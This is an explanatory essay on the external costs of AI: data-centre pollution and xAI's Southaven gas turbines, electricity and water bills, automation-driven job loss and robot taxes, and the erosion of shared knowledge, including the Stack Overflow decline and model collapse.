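Most of the pollution comes from power plants, which may be hundreds of miles from the computers. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated its health effects in *Health-Informed Computing*, a paper first released as *The Unpaid Toll*. They divided the American grid into 14 regions and worked out what share of each region's electricity went to data centres. In a computer model from the Environmental Protection Agency, they then cut the emissions of every power plant in a region by the same percentage. The model estimated the change in deaths, illnesses and health costs in dollars for each county. They also included data centres' backup diesel generators, assuming that these emit a tenth of what their permits allow.

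Han and colleagues estimate that pollution from American data centres caused about 430 deaths in 2023 and health costs of $6.7 billion, with a range from $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion. The $6.7 billion is equal to 44 per cent of what the data centres paid for their electricity. They expect the cost to reach $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion in 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows. The average American household bore $47 of the cost in 2023, while households in the worst-affected county bore about seven times as much. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

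Nicholas Muller, one of the economists who compared each industry's pollution damage with its value added, has since estimated the damage from data centres alone. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) puts the damage from the roughly 2,800 centres operating in 2025 at $24.6 billion, with a range from $10 billion to $33 billion. To estimate their electricity use, Muller scaled up each centre's computing power to include cooling and other equipment, and assumed that the centres run at 55 per cent of capacity. He then calculated the damage from the resulting 251 terawatt-hours using each region's emissions per unit of electricity.

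About four-fifths of Muller's total is climate damage, which he valued at $190 per ton of carbon dioxide. At $50 per ton, the total falls to $9.9 billion. Only about $4.6 billion of the total is harm to people who breathe the pollution, because climate damage falls on the whole world. That $4.6 billion is $18 per megawatt-hour, about half of Han and colleagues' $38. Muller counted only deaths and mostly used the plants' recorded emissions for 2025. Han and colleagues also counted illnesses, and their emissions data reflect regulations as of May 2018. These differences probably explain much of the gap.

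Both studies calculate data centres' pollution from the average for their region's electricity. A corrective tax would need to be based on the pollution from generating one more megawatt-hour. That extra electricity usually comes from a gas or coal plant, because nuclear plants and wind farms already produce as much as they can. A new data centre may therefore cause more pollution than either study suggests. Han and colleagues also note that demand from data centres is delaying the closure of some coal plants.

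### What critics dispute

The blogger Andy Masley, in *A crash course on US air pollution*, thinks the estimate by Han and colleagues is easy to misread. He expects data centres to cause serious local problems but doubts that they will stand out as a national one. By the figures he uses, outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, so 430 deaths are about half of one per cent of that total. Han and colleagues largely agree, calling the national effect modest and putting it at 1.3 per cent of the health damage from burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings.

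Masley is right about the size of the problem, but a small share of a big problem can still justify a charge. The right charge depends on the harm per megawatt-hour, and $18 to $38 of harm is a lot when the average commercial price is $134. Any other user of the same electricity does the same harm, though. A Carnegie Endowment interview with Masley discusses this point, that a data centre's electricity and water use should be compared with that of other industries. Because the harm is the same whoever buys the power, there is good reason to charge power plants for their emissions.

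Critics also ask how much of the damage comes from AI, since data centres store email and stream films too. Muller found that 121 cryptocurrency mines caused a quarter of the damage in his study. He used an estimate that AI accounts for about 15 per cent of data centres' energy use, which puts AI's share of the damage at $3.7 billion. That share is probably growing, because much of the new construction is for AI. The centres that companies were planning in late 2025 would add $20.8 billion a year to the total damage.

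Muller compares the $3.7 billion with what AI might add to the economy. If AI raised American output by 0.5 per cent, the damage would be 2.4 per cent of the gain. This is a good reason not to give up AI over its electricity use. It doesn't show that AI companies should pollute for free, because most of the gain goes to people who buy or sell AI, while the damage falls on people who do neither.

### The turbines in Southaven

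The damage is easier to see where a company generates its own power. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid couldn't supply enough electricity as soon as xAI wanted it, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. So the company put gas turbines on a site just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 it had 69 of them, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, similar to that of Mississippi's largest power plants.

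People nearby told Gaffney about a constant drone, like a plane that takes off and never leaves. A $7 million sound wall has done little to stop it. One couple near the site have a mortgage of about $500 a month and don't believe they could afford to move, so Coase's cheap solution of having the neighbours leave would be expensive for them.

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no air permits. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). xAI does not publish the turbines' hourly emissions, and the nearest recently active government monitor for nitrogen dioxide is about 25 kilometres away.

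Qiang and colleagues therefore measured the pollution with a satellite that records nitrogen dioxide over North America every hour of daylight. They took the amount within 5 kilometres of the turbines, subtracted the amount over similar land 10 to 20 kilometres away, and compared the result for April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years. The excess near the turbines had grown by an amount equal to about half the earlier average level around the site. In data from a second satellite, this was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the United States since 2020.

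The increase probably came from xAI's turbines rather than from traffic or the two older power plants nearby. It grew as xAI added turbines, followed the wind, and was strongest when the wind was too weak to carry the gas away. The older plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. This is much stronger evidence than a map of who lives near data centres. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* found that about 4 million people live within a mile of 550 regulated data centres, in areas with more pollution than is typical, but some of those areas might have had dirty air before the data centres arrived.

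About 116,000 people live in the part of Southaven and Memphis where the increase was largest. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, 76 per cent are Black and 27 per cent are poor. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines' nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, a loss of $49 million. The estimated number of deaths nearly doubles when it is based on a newer study of how deadly fine particles are. Only 18 per cent of the deaths occur in Mississippi, which allowed the turbines. Another 35 per cent occur in Tennessee and the rest in other states, because the wind carries the gas a long way during the hours it takes to turn into particles.

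The $49 million figure covers little of the harm to the closest neighbours. It leaves out noise, ozone, directly emitted soot, and asthma from nitrogen dioxide. But the turbines may be no deadlier overall than the grid. When Qiang and colleagues add soot and sulphur dioxide, their main model estimates about the same damage per megawatt-hour for the turbines as for grid power, some of which comes from coal.

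A device called selective catalytic reduction, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, would remove most of the harm. Fourteen of the turbines already have one. The turbines without it generated 78 per cent of the electricity from April to July but emitted 98 per cent of the nitrogen oxides. Whether the device is worth its price on a new turbine depends on which benefits the regulator counts:

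| Benefits counted | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|
| One year, all states | 0.18 |
| Two years, all states | 0.33–0.34 |
| 30 years, all states | 1.49–1.62 |
| 30 years, Mississippi only | 0.27–0.29 |

A regulator that looks only at a turbine's one-year stay, or only at its own state, will reject a device that is worth having. The turbine then moves to another site, where the next regulator can reach the same conclusion. Qiang and colleagues recommend emission standards that stay with the turbine when it moves.

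A charge per ton would also apply wherever the turbine went. The damage is roughly $26,000 per metric ton of nitrogen oxides, and the device costs $13,100 to $14,300 for each ton it removes over 30 years, so the turbines' owner would have good reason to fit it before leasing them out. But the charge would probably not have persuaded xAI to wait for the grid. Each megawatt of turbines without the device does about $38,000 of damage a year, while an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to an estimate from the energy-data firm Cleanview that Gaffney cites.

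### Where the dispute stands

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 for running the turbines without permits, seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A century earlier, courts had refused to shut Pittsburgh's coke ovens because they considered coke too valuable.

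This time the court rejected the Justice Department's request to end the case, on 19 October. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request for dismissal. She found that the regulator's letter did not bind the court and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" exempt from permits. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. The company has asked a federal appeals court to pause the suit, arguing that the military relies on Grok for targeting (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*).

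Nguyen (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* that xAI has agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove all 69 turbines. A permanent gas plant, which must have the pollution controls, is being built on the same site. But Qiang and colleagues point out that the order of removal is backwards. The turbines with controls must go by the end of 2026, while most of those without can stay until some time between March and July 2027.

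### Higher bills

AEP Ohio, an electricity company in a state with many data centres, told residential customers to expect a $27 bill increase in June 2025. Faivre and Cen attribute the increase partly to demand from data centres. Such an increase can include both a price effect and a true external cost.

Electricity gets more expensive when demand grows faster than companies can build power plants. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia, pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of these promises for one year, nearly two-thirds of the total. Much of this money goes to the owners of existing plants, so the added cost is mostly a pecuniary effect (a transfer from customers to plant owners), but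 it can still leave families unable to pay their bills.

When a utility spreads the cost of a power line that only a data centre needs over all its customers, the share that other customers pay is an external cost. This can happen even if the data centre pays the same rates as everyone else. Suppose a utility builds lines for a centre that has reserved 500 megawatts. The lines cost $60 million a year to pay off, so the utility charges $120,000 a year for each megawatt used. If the centre uses only 200 megawatts, it pays $24 million, and the utility charges a million households the other $36 million, or $36 each.

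Ohio's utilities commission has approved a tariff to prevent this. Large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. In the example, the centre would pay $51 million for 425 megawatts, and each household would pay $9 instead of $36. The tariff also discourages developers from reserving capacity for projects they may never build, since utilities base their construction plans partly on those reservations.

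Faivre and Cen note that critics find flaws in the tariff. Some limits are clear from its terms. Power lines last for decades, so households could still pay for a line whose only user leaves after 12 years. A minimum payment is worth nothing if the company that owes it goes bankrupt. *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026) describes the industry's increasing reliance on debt, which makes bankruptcy a real possibility. A minimum payment for capacity also doesn't address the price of the electricity itself.

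### Water

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and they need the most on hot days, when everyone else does too. A town's pipes and pumps have to meet demand on the day it is highest, so a centre that uses little water over a year can still force the town to expand its system, or leave nearby homes with low pressure. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) examines how data centres affect public water systems, which is a more useful question than how many gallons the whole industry uses.

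If the centre pays for the extra pipes, its neighbours may lose nothing, but the cost is external if local taxpayers pay for them or taps run dry. Faivre and Cen report that taxpayers often help pay for such upgrades, and that communities have described interruptions in their water supply. Those accounts are much weaker evidence than the satellite measurements in Southaven, and they don't show how common the problem is.

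### Local votes on data centres

The damage data centres do, relative to the value their industry adds, varies widely from state to state. Muller found that in North Dakota the damage is more than five times the value added, while for the whole country it is about 5 per cent. Some American communities voted on local measures about data centres on 3 November 2026.

A local vote is a reasonable way to deal with noise or a shortage of water, because the voters are the ones who live with it. It works less well for air pollution and electricity prices, which also affect people outside the town. A project that one town rejects may move to another on the same grid, and the first town gives up the tax revenue. Northern Virginia's two biggest data-centre counties collect about $1.2 billion a year in local taxes, by Masley's account. Han and colleagues estimate that backup generators at Virginia's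 data centres cause $220 million to $300 million of harm a year, some of it as far away as Long Island. In Southaven, a vote on the turbines would have excluded most of the people in the polluted area, because they live in Tennessee.

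## Is job loss from automation an external cost?

Economists usually don't count job loss from automation as an external cost. Suppose clerks earn $50,000 a year until someone sells software that does the same work for $40,000. Employers will now pay a clerk no more than $40,000, so every clerk who stays loses $10,000, and her employer gains the same amount (or its customers do, if competition brings prices down). A clerk who can earn $45,000 in another line of work leaves. She loses $5,000 and her old employer saves $10,000, so society gains $5,000 overall. These losses are pecuniary because they come only from a change in the price of a clerk's time.

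The answer changes if the clerk's wage is higher than anyone else would pay her. Suppose a company pays a clerk $50,000 because of a union agreement, and she could earn only $40,000 elsewhere. If software that does her job costs $45,000, the company buys it and saves $5,000. The clerk loses $10,000, so together they are $5,000 worse off. The cost to society of her work was the $40,000 she could earn elsewhere, and the company replaced it with software that costs $45,000. A $10,000 tax on replacing her would have prevented this, but the company would still have saved money by buying software that cost $30,000.

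Job loss from automation is an external cost only when the job pays more than the worker could get elsewhere. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have studied whether automation tends to target such jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) mentions their work but makes a different argument, in which the harm falls mainly on other companies.

### The layoff trap

A laid-off worker spends less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to businesses other than the one that laid her off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this effect, and the example below uses the proportions from one of their illustrations.

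Seven identical firms each employ 100 people at $50,000. AI can do a worker's job for $15,000, which saves $35,000. A laid-off worker replaces 30 per cent of her old pay through a new job or benefits, so she loses $35,000 of income. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, so each layoff costs the industry $17,500 in sales. The firms share sales equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses $2,500 and its six rivals lose the other $15,000.

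The cost of adapting a job to AI rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to $50,000 for the hardest. A firm deciding alone automates jobs until that cost reaches $35,000 − $2,500 = $32,500, at 65 workers. If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at $35,000 − $17,500 = $17,500, or 35 workers.

| For each firm | Deciding alone | Deciding together |
|---|---|---|
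| Workers replaced | 65 | 35 |
| Profit, compared with no automation | +$81,250 | +$306,250 |
| Income lost by former workers | $2,275,000 | $1,225,000 |

Both owners and workers do better when the firms stop at 35. But a firm that then replaced 30 more people would gain $225,000, and each rival would lose $75,000. Every firm has this incentive whatever the others do, so they all end up at 65 even if they all foresee the result. More competition makes the problem worse, while a single firm with no rivals would stop at 35 because it would bear the whole loss itself.

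The tax that corrects this equals the sales each layoff takes from rivals:

w × s × (1 − r) × (1 − 1/N).

Here w is the wage, s is the share of income that workers spend in the industry, r is the share of lost pay that they replace, and N is the number of firms. In the example, the tax is $15,000 per worker replaced, which doubles the price of the AI.

### Why other remedies fall short

A basic income raises sales by the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so it gives no firm a reason to automate less. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes 30 per cent of whatever a firm earns, the most profitable number of layoffs is still 65.

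Retraining reduces the harm. If laid-off workers recovered 65 per cent of their pay instead of 30, each layoff would cost the industry $8,750 in sales instead of $17,500. If they moved into better-paid jobs than they had before, sales would rise, and firms would automate too little because most of the extra sales would go to their rivals. In that case, the government should subsidise automation.

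Giving workers a share of profits also helps, but no firm would volunteer to do it, because a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back about 7 cents in sales. The firms can't easily agree to automate less, either. If four of the seven made a pact, they would replace 50 workers each, and the other three would still replace 65. Each member of the pact would gain by cheating, and the others could not easily see how much it had automated. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff doesn't solve the problem, because the lost sales fall on other firms.

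Better AI doesn't solve the problem either. If AI also lets a firm produce more, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but when they all do this, none of them gains any customers.

### What the model leaves out

The result depends heavily on the assumption that owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption in a version with no adapting costs, the problem disappears if owners spend enough. With the numbers above, they would have to spend half their income, the same share as the workers. With adapting costs, owners' spending shrinks the problem but does not eliminate it. Owners may also spend their gains in other industries, which a one-industry model leaves out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that including other industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in each one would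 reduce sales in the rest.

In the basic model, firms produce and sell exactly as much as before, and lost spending only lowers the price. People who still have money pay less for the same goods, but this gain doesn't appear in the model's total because it adds up profits and wages in dollars. Much of the harm to rival firms is therefore pecuniary, and seven firms that agreed to limit automation to keep their prices up would look a lot like a cartel. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge part of this when they discuss AI that raises output, saying that their measure understates what consumers gain.

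Automation causes real waste if laid-off workers want jobs but can't find them because people are spending too little. Whether that happens depends partly on the central bank. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), automation moves income from workers, who spend it, to owners of capital, who save more of it, and no firm takes into account the sales that other firms lose as a result. If policy doesn't respond, the economy can fall into a slump with high unemployment. But if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' spending rises later because the growth in output outweighs the fall in their share of it.

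Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to maintaining full employment. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall to keep everyone in work, and since employers rarely cut pay, this happens through inflation. Later, weak spending may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and central banks can't easily cut rates that far. They therefore favour employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which make workers cheaper to hire and also raise their incomes. This seems a better first response than a tax on automation, because it supports spending without giving up the gain in productivity. Sales lost to weak spending are then an external cost only to the extent that governments and central banks fail to keep people employed.

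The basic-income campaigner Scott Santens accepts the tax but, in an article for Forward Future, disputes what the model implies about basic income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do say that their result doesn't apply to every design, since they model a basic income as a fixed addition to spending. Payments aimed at people who lose their jobs would reduce the harm. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (Santens 2026) proposes letting companies avoid the tax if they share the gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay or lower prices.

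### Lost tax revenue

Governments collect income and payroll taxes on wages, so a layoff can cost taxpayers money. Suppose a clerk costs her employer $50,000, including $12,500 in taxes, and she would not work for less than the $37,500 she takes home. Software that does her job costs $45,000. The company buys it and saves $5,000, the clerk stops working, and the government loses $12,500. Society is $7,500 worse off, because software that cost $45,000 replaced work she would have done for $37,500.

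Economists call this a fiscal externality. It is an external cost because it falls on other taxpayers and doesn't work through prices. Its size depends partly on whether the clerk finds another job at the same pay, in which case the government loses nothing. The company that sells the software also pays some tax.

In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan points out that an American firm pays social security contributions for every worker but not for AI. He suggests a tax on the tokens a firm uses, set low at first and raised with experience. He would also give firms a tax credit for training workers. A firm could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stays employed, even if she moves to another company.

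Bill Gates has made a simpler argument, that governments should tax robots to replace the tax revenue lost when jobs disappear. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, reject it because in their model automation raises both output and total tax revenue. They are probably right that a shortfall is not inevitable, but this doesn't answer Rajan's argument, because total revenue can rise while the tax system still pushes some firms to buy software for work that a person could have done at a lower cost to society. Cutting taxes on labour is the most direct way to remove that bias, though the government then has to raise the money somewhere else.

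### Taxing robots in order to redistribute

Rebelo and colleagues recommend a robot tax, but not because of any external cost. Economists normally advise against taxing things that firms buy to make other things, because the tax leads firms to choose wasteful methods. They normally prefer to let output grow and share the gains through income tax. If a government could give each kind of worker a separate payment, the best robot tax would be zero.

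In practice, governments see what people earn but not what kind of work they could do. Suppose a government gives generous help to everyone on a low income because it wants to support routine workers, whose jobs robots can do. An engineer could then work a few hours a week, earn as much as a routine worker does full time, and collect the same help. A robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay between them, so the engineer has less reason to do this, and the government can afford to be more generous.

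In the model, workers choose an occupation when they are young and can't change it. The best tax is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next and 0.6 per cent in the one after that. It falls to zero once everyone who chose an occupation before the policy began has retired. The government has to keep its promise to end the tax, though in every decade it would be tempted to help the latest group of routine workers. Young people who expected this help would have less reason to train for other work.

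Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming as much about how firms use robots. Their formula requires evidence of how robots change wages at each level of income. They took this from research on the United States from 1990 to 2007, which found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 per cent. Their draft of April 2022 put the best tax at 3.78 to 6.42 per cent. The published version gives a lower range, 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*. Werning called people who want a steep tax "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects wages less.

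| Model | Reason for the tax | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Redistribution | 5.1% of a robot's price, falling to zero after 30 years |
| Costinot and Werning's published version, as reported by Dizikes | Redistribution | 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (example above) | Sales lost by rival firms | 100% of the price of the AI |

The tax in the last row is nearly twenty times the highest of the others, but it comes from illustrative numbers, while the other two are based on American data. It also depends on the assumption that nobody else acts to maintain spending.

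Slow adjustment is a separate argument that falls between redistribution and external cost. As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas summarise it, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi show that automation can be inefficient when laid-off workers can't borrow while they look for new work. The company may then save a dollar by imposing a loss that the worker values at far more than a dollar. Loans or wage insurance would address this more directly than a tax on AI, but a tax that slowed automation would help if governments couldn't provide them.

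Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to move to new ones over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only about one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining.

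### What has happened to jobs so far

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this estimate from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research and policy groups. The shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of the expected 33.4 million jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, this is because companies have stopped hiring, not because they are laying people off.

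The report also warns that AI may not explain the whole gap. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and have since cut back, but that alone would only return employment to its earlier path, not push it 1.5 million jobs below. Higher interest rates could have done that. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers which find that hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall after interest rates started rising in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out that November, so AI can't have started the decline.

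Other evidence suggests that AI is probably responsible for some of the missing jobs, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

Layoffs are a poor measure of how many jobs AI has replaced. Companies blamed AI for nearly 55,000 American job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5 per cent of the total, according to Fortune (2026). Some of those cuts might have happened anyway, and the count leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics suggested that a better test is whether output per worker grows faster, as it should if machines are replacing people on a large scale.

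AI may also be affecting pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared occupations that use AI heavily with those that use it less, before and after 2023. They found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in the occupations that use AI heavily and no detectable effect on employment. They estimated that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. If that is right, most of the harm so far is pecuniary, because employers save what workers lose.

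The same study found the largest losses among low-paid workers and detected none among top earners. In the two robot-tax models, the case for a tax rests on robots widening the gap between low-paid and well-paid workers. If AI mainly replaced well-paid office staff, it might narrow that gap, which would weaken or even reverse the case for a tax. The missing white-collar jobs suggest that AI is narrowing the gap, but Edlich and Slok's wage figures suggest the opposite.

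Total employment has grown by about 3.7 million since April 2023, which gives little support to the idea that AI is already destroying demand across the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't claim that it is. They say the sign would be falling profits together with mass layoffs, on a larger scale than has happened so far. Much of the effect may still be to come. Rajan cites a government survey which found that in May 2026 only 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI in any part of their business.

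The fall in entry-level hiring may be creating an external cost that none of these models includes. A company that trains a junior accountant pays for experience that later employers will also use. If AI does the junior work more cheaply, the company has less reason to train anyone, and it can still hire experienced people from firms that do. When most firms do this, too few people learn the job. The Burning Glass report warns that young workers could lose the experience they need to advance, but nobody has yet estimated what that would cost other employers.

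## What if the damage falls on shared knowledge?

Some of what people learn is useful to many others. A programmer who spends an afternoon tracking down a rare bug mostly wants to fix her own system. If she then posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, thousands of strangers may save an afternoon each, and none of them will pay her. If she asks an AI instead, she considers the time she saves but not the loss to the strangers who would have used her answer. Their loss is an external cost, though an unusual one because it comes from an answer that was never written.

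### Why better advice can leave people knowing less

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model the loss of shared knowledge in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. People in their model need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how shares and bonds work. Personal knowledge concerns one's own case, such as how much risk an investor can take. People learn both at once, but they make the effort for the personal knowledge. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small for her to care about, but the contributions add up across a community, and the next generation inherits the total.

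AI gives people advice about their own case, so they gain less from working out the answer themselves. More general knowledge increases that gain. For example, a doctor learns more from a patient's symptoms if she understands the disease.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a person's errors. For personal knowledge, the precision of the AI's advice simply adds to whatever the person has learned herself. If X is the precision of general knowledge, the next generation inherits X′, where

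1 ÷ X′ = 1 ÷ (X + contributions) + D.

D is how much the world changes between generations, which makes old knowledge go out of date. If nobody contributes, X shrinks towards zero.

The table works this out for simple numbers. A decision succeeds only if a person gets both parts right, meaning that each error is smaller than 1. Each row shows where a community settles after many generations. On this scale, someone who learns nothing about her own case has a precision of 1. (Effort e costs e² ÷ 2, each unit adds 1 to a person's own precision and 1 to the store, ten people share the store, and D is 1.)

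| Precision of AI advice | Learning effort (no AI = 100) | General part right | Personal part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 58% | 71% | 41% |
| 1 | 42 | 52% | 85% | 44% |
| 2 | 19 | 46% | 92% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 29% | 99% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 12% | 99.9% | 12% |

A little AI helps, but a lot does harm that the first users would not notice. When AI with a precision of 5 arrives, people's success rate first rises from 41 to 57 per cent, because they still have the old store of general knowledge. Then they study less, their successors inherit less knowledge, and the success rate settles at 29 per cent. No generation makes a mistake by using the AI, since each would do even worse without it.

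### What the result needs

General knowledge shrinks in every case in the table, but it doesn't vanish. It can vanish, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, only if effort responds very strongly to its reward. The elasticity of effort has to be above 4, which means that a 10 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by more than a third.

The number 4 comes from what happens when the store is small. Suppose people make just enough effort to maintain a small store, and it then halves. Maintaining it now takes only a quarter of the effort, but the reward for effort has fallen by about 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than the quarter needed, so the store recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, so the store shrinks again. Even then, a community that starts with a large store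 can keep it if the AI's advice isn't too precise. Past a certain precision, every community loses its store, whatever its starting size.

Nobody has measured this elasticity, as *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to be lower where institutions set a minimum, as medical schools do by requiring years of training. Collapse is therefore only a possibility. The milder result, that better personal advice shrinks the common store, holds at any elasticity, but it depends on other assumptions that are also open to question.

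One assumption is that personal advice is worthless to someone with no general knowledge. This seems too strong for many everyday decisions, since a patient can recover by taking the right pill without knowing why it works. Another assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That is already false in mathematics, where AI finds new proofs and a computer can check them. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add to general knowledge, it no longer falls to zero, although more precise personal advice still reduces it. This second assumption fits better where checking is slow or expensive, as in much of medicine.

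In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects to a different simplification, that everyone in a generation of the model is identical and the generations never overlap. The model therefore leaves out older people who pass on what they know, and she argues that including them would change its results about stability.

The paper's own remedy is for a regulator to make the AI's personal advice less precise, after a temporary ban if the store of shared knowledge is already low. Officials would have to make a product worse on purpose, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this politically infeasible. Helping people pool what they learn is a better place to start, because in the model it raises welfare at every level of AI precision.

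### The questions programmers stopped asking

Stack Overflow provides the best evidence that AI reduces contributions to public knowledge. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared weekly posts there with weekly posts on its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, for all of which ChatGPT was likely to be a poorer substitute. After ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 per cent relative to the other four sites. A general loss of interest in forums would have affected all five, so ChatGPT is the likely cause. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a later estimate of a 25 per cent fall within six months, and another study which found that the decline was concentrated among newer users.

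The fall has since become much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied data-centre pollution) followed about 2.3 million questions on 30 programming languages from November 2020 to November 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80 per cent below the level projected from the earlier trend. This design is weaker than a comparison with other sites because it extends a two-year trend for three more years, but the gap is too large for an error in the trend to explain much of it.

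Easy questions declined the most. The team had an AI model sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty, after checking it against questions that four people had sorted. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to under 7 per cent, while advanced ones rose from 15 per cent to 54 per cent. But the total was shrinking. If questions about Python fell by the same 80 per cent, the number of advanced questions probably fell too, to about a quarter below the old trend.

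The loss of public knowledge is harder to estimate. Many basic questions repeat ones that the site answered years ago, so other readers lose little when a newcomer asks a chatbot instead. People also still bring new subjects to the site. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface grew nearly nineteenfold as a share of the total, though from almost nothing. The larger risk is that newcomers who never ask easy questions will not become the experts who answer hard ones. Han and colleagues raise this concern, but their data cover questions, not how people's skills develop.

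AI companies depend on the same shared knowledge. Early language models such as Meta's LLaMA were trained on text from Stack Overflow's parent network, and OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow in 2024. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) models an AI service that competes with a forum, where the forum is more useful the more people use it. In the model, the training schedule that earns the AI company the most can leave users worse off than if they had only the forum. The title refers to a traffic puzzle in which adding a road can slow everyone down.

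### Cheap text and the next model

People can also spoil a store of knowledge by adding to it. Suppose a web page costs one cent to generate and earns two cents from advertising, so its publisher makes one cent. If the page is worthless and 50 readers each spend ten seconds finding that out, they lose $2.50 worth of time in total at $18 an hour. Before AI, a person had to write such a page, and few people would have done that for two cents.

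A levy on generated text would stop many of these pages, but it would also apply to useful ones. Stack Overflow instead banned AI-generated content soon after ChatGPT came out, but has enforced the ban imperfectly.

Companies that train AI on text from the web are also victims. In 2024 the computer scientist Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models can get worse when each one learns from the output of the one before, a problem called model collapse. Chance alone can cause some of this. Suppose one page in 100 describes a rare disease, and each new model learns only from 100 pages that the previous model generated. The chance that none of the first model's pages mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. By the second round, the chance that the disease has disappeared is 53 per cent. Once it has disappeared it can't return, because later models have no pages about it to learn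 from.

If every model also trains on the original 100 pages, the disease never drops out. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, who cite two later studies, generated text works well as a supplement to real text, often as a rewording of it, and mainly makes training more efficient. Models trained only on generated text can still get worse. The 2024 result is therefore a reason to keep human writing in the training data, but it doesn't mean AI must decline as generated text spreads.

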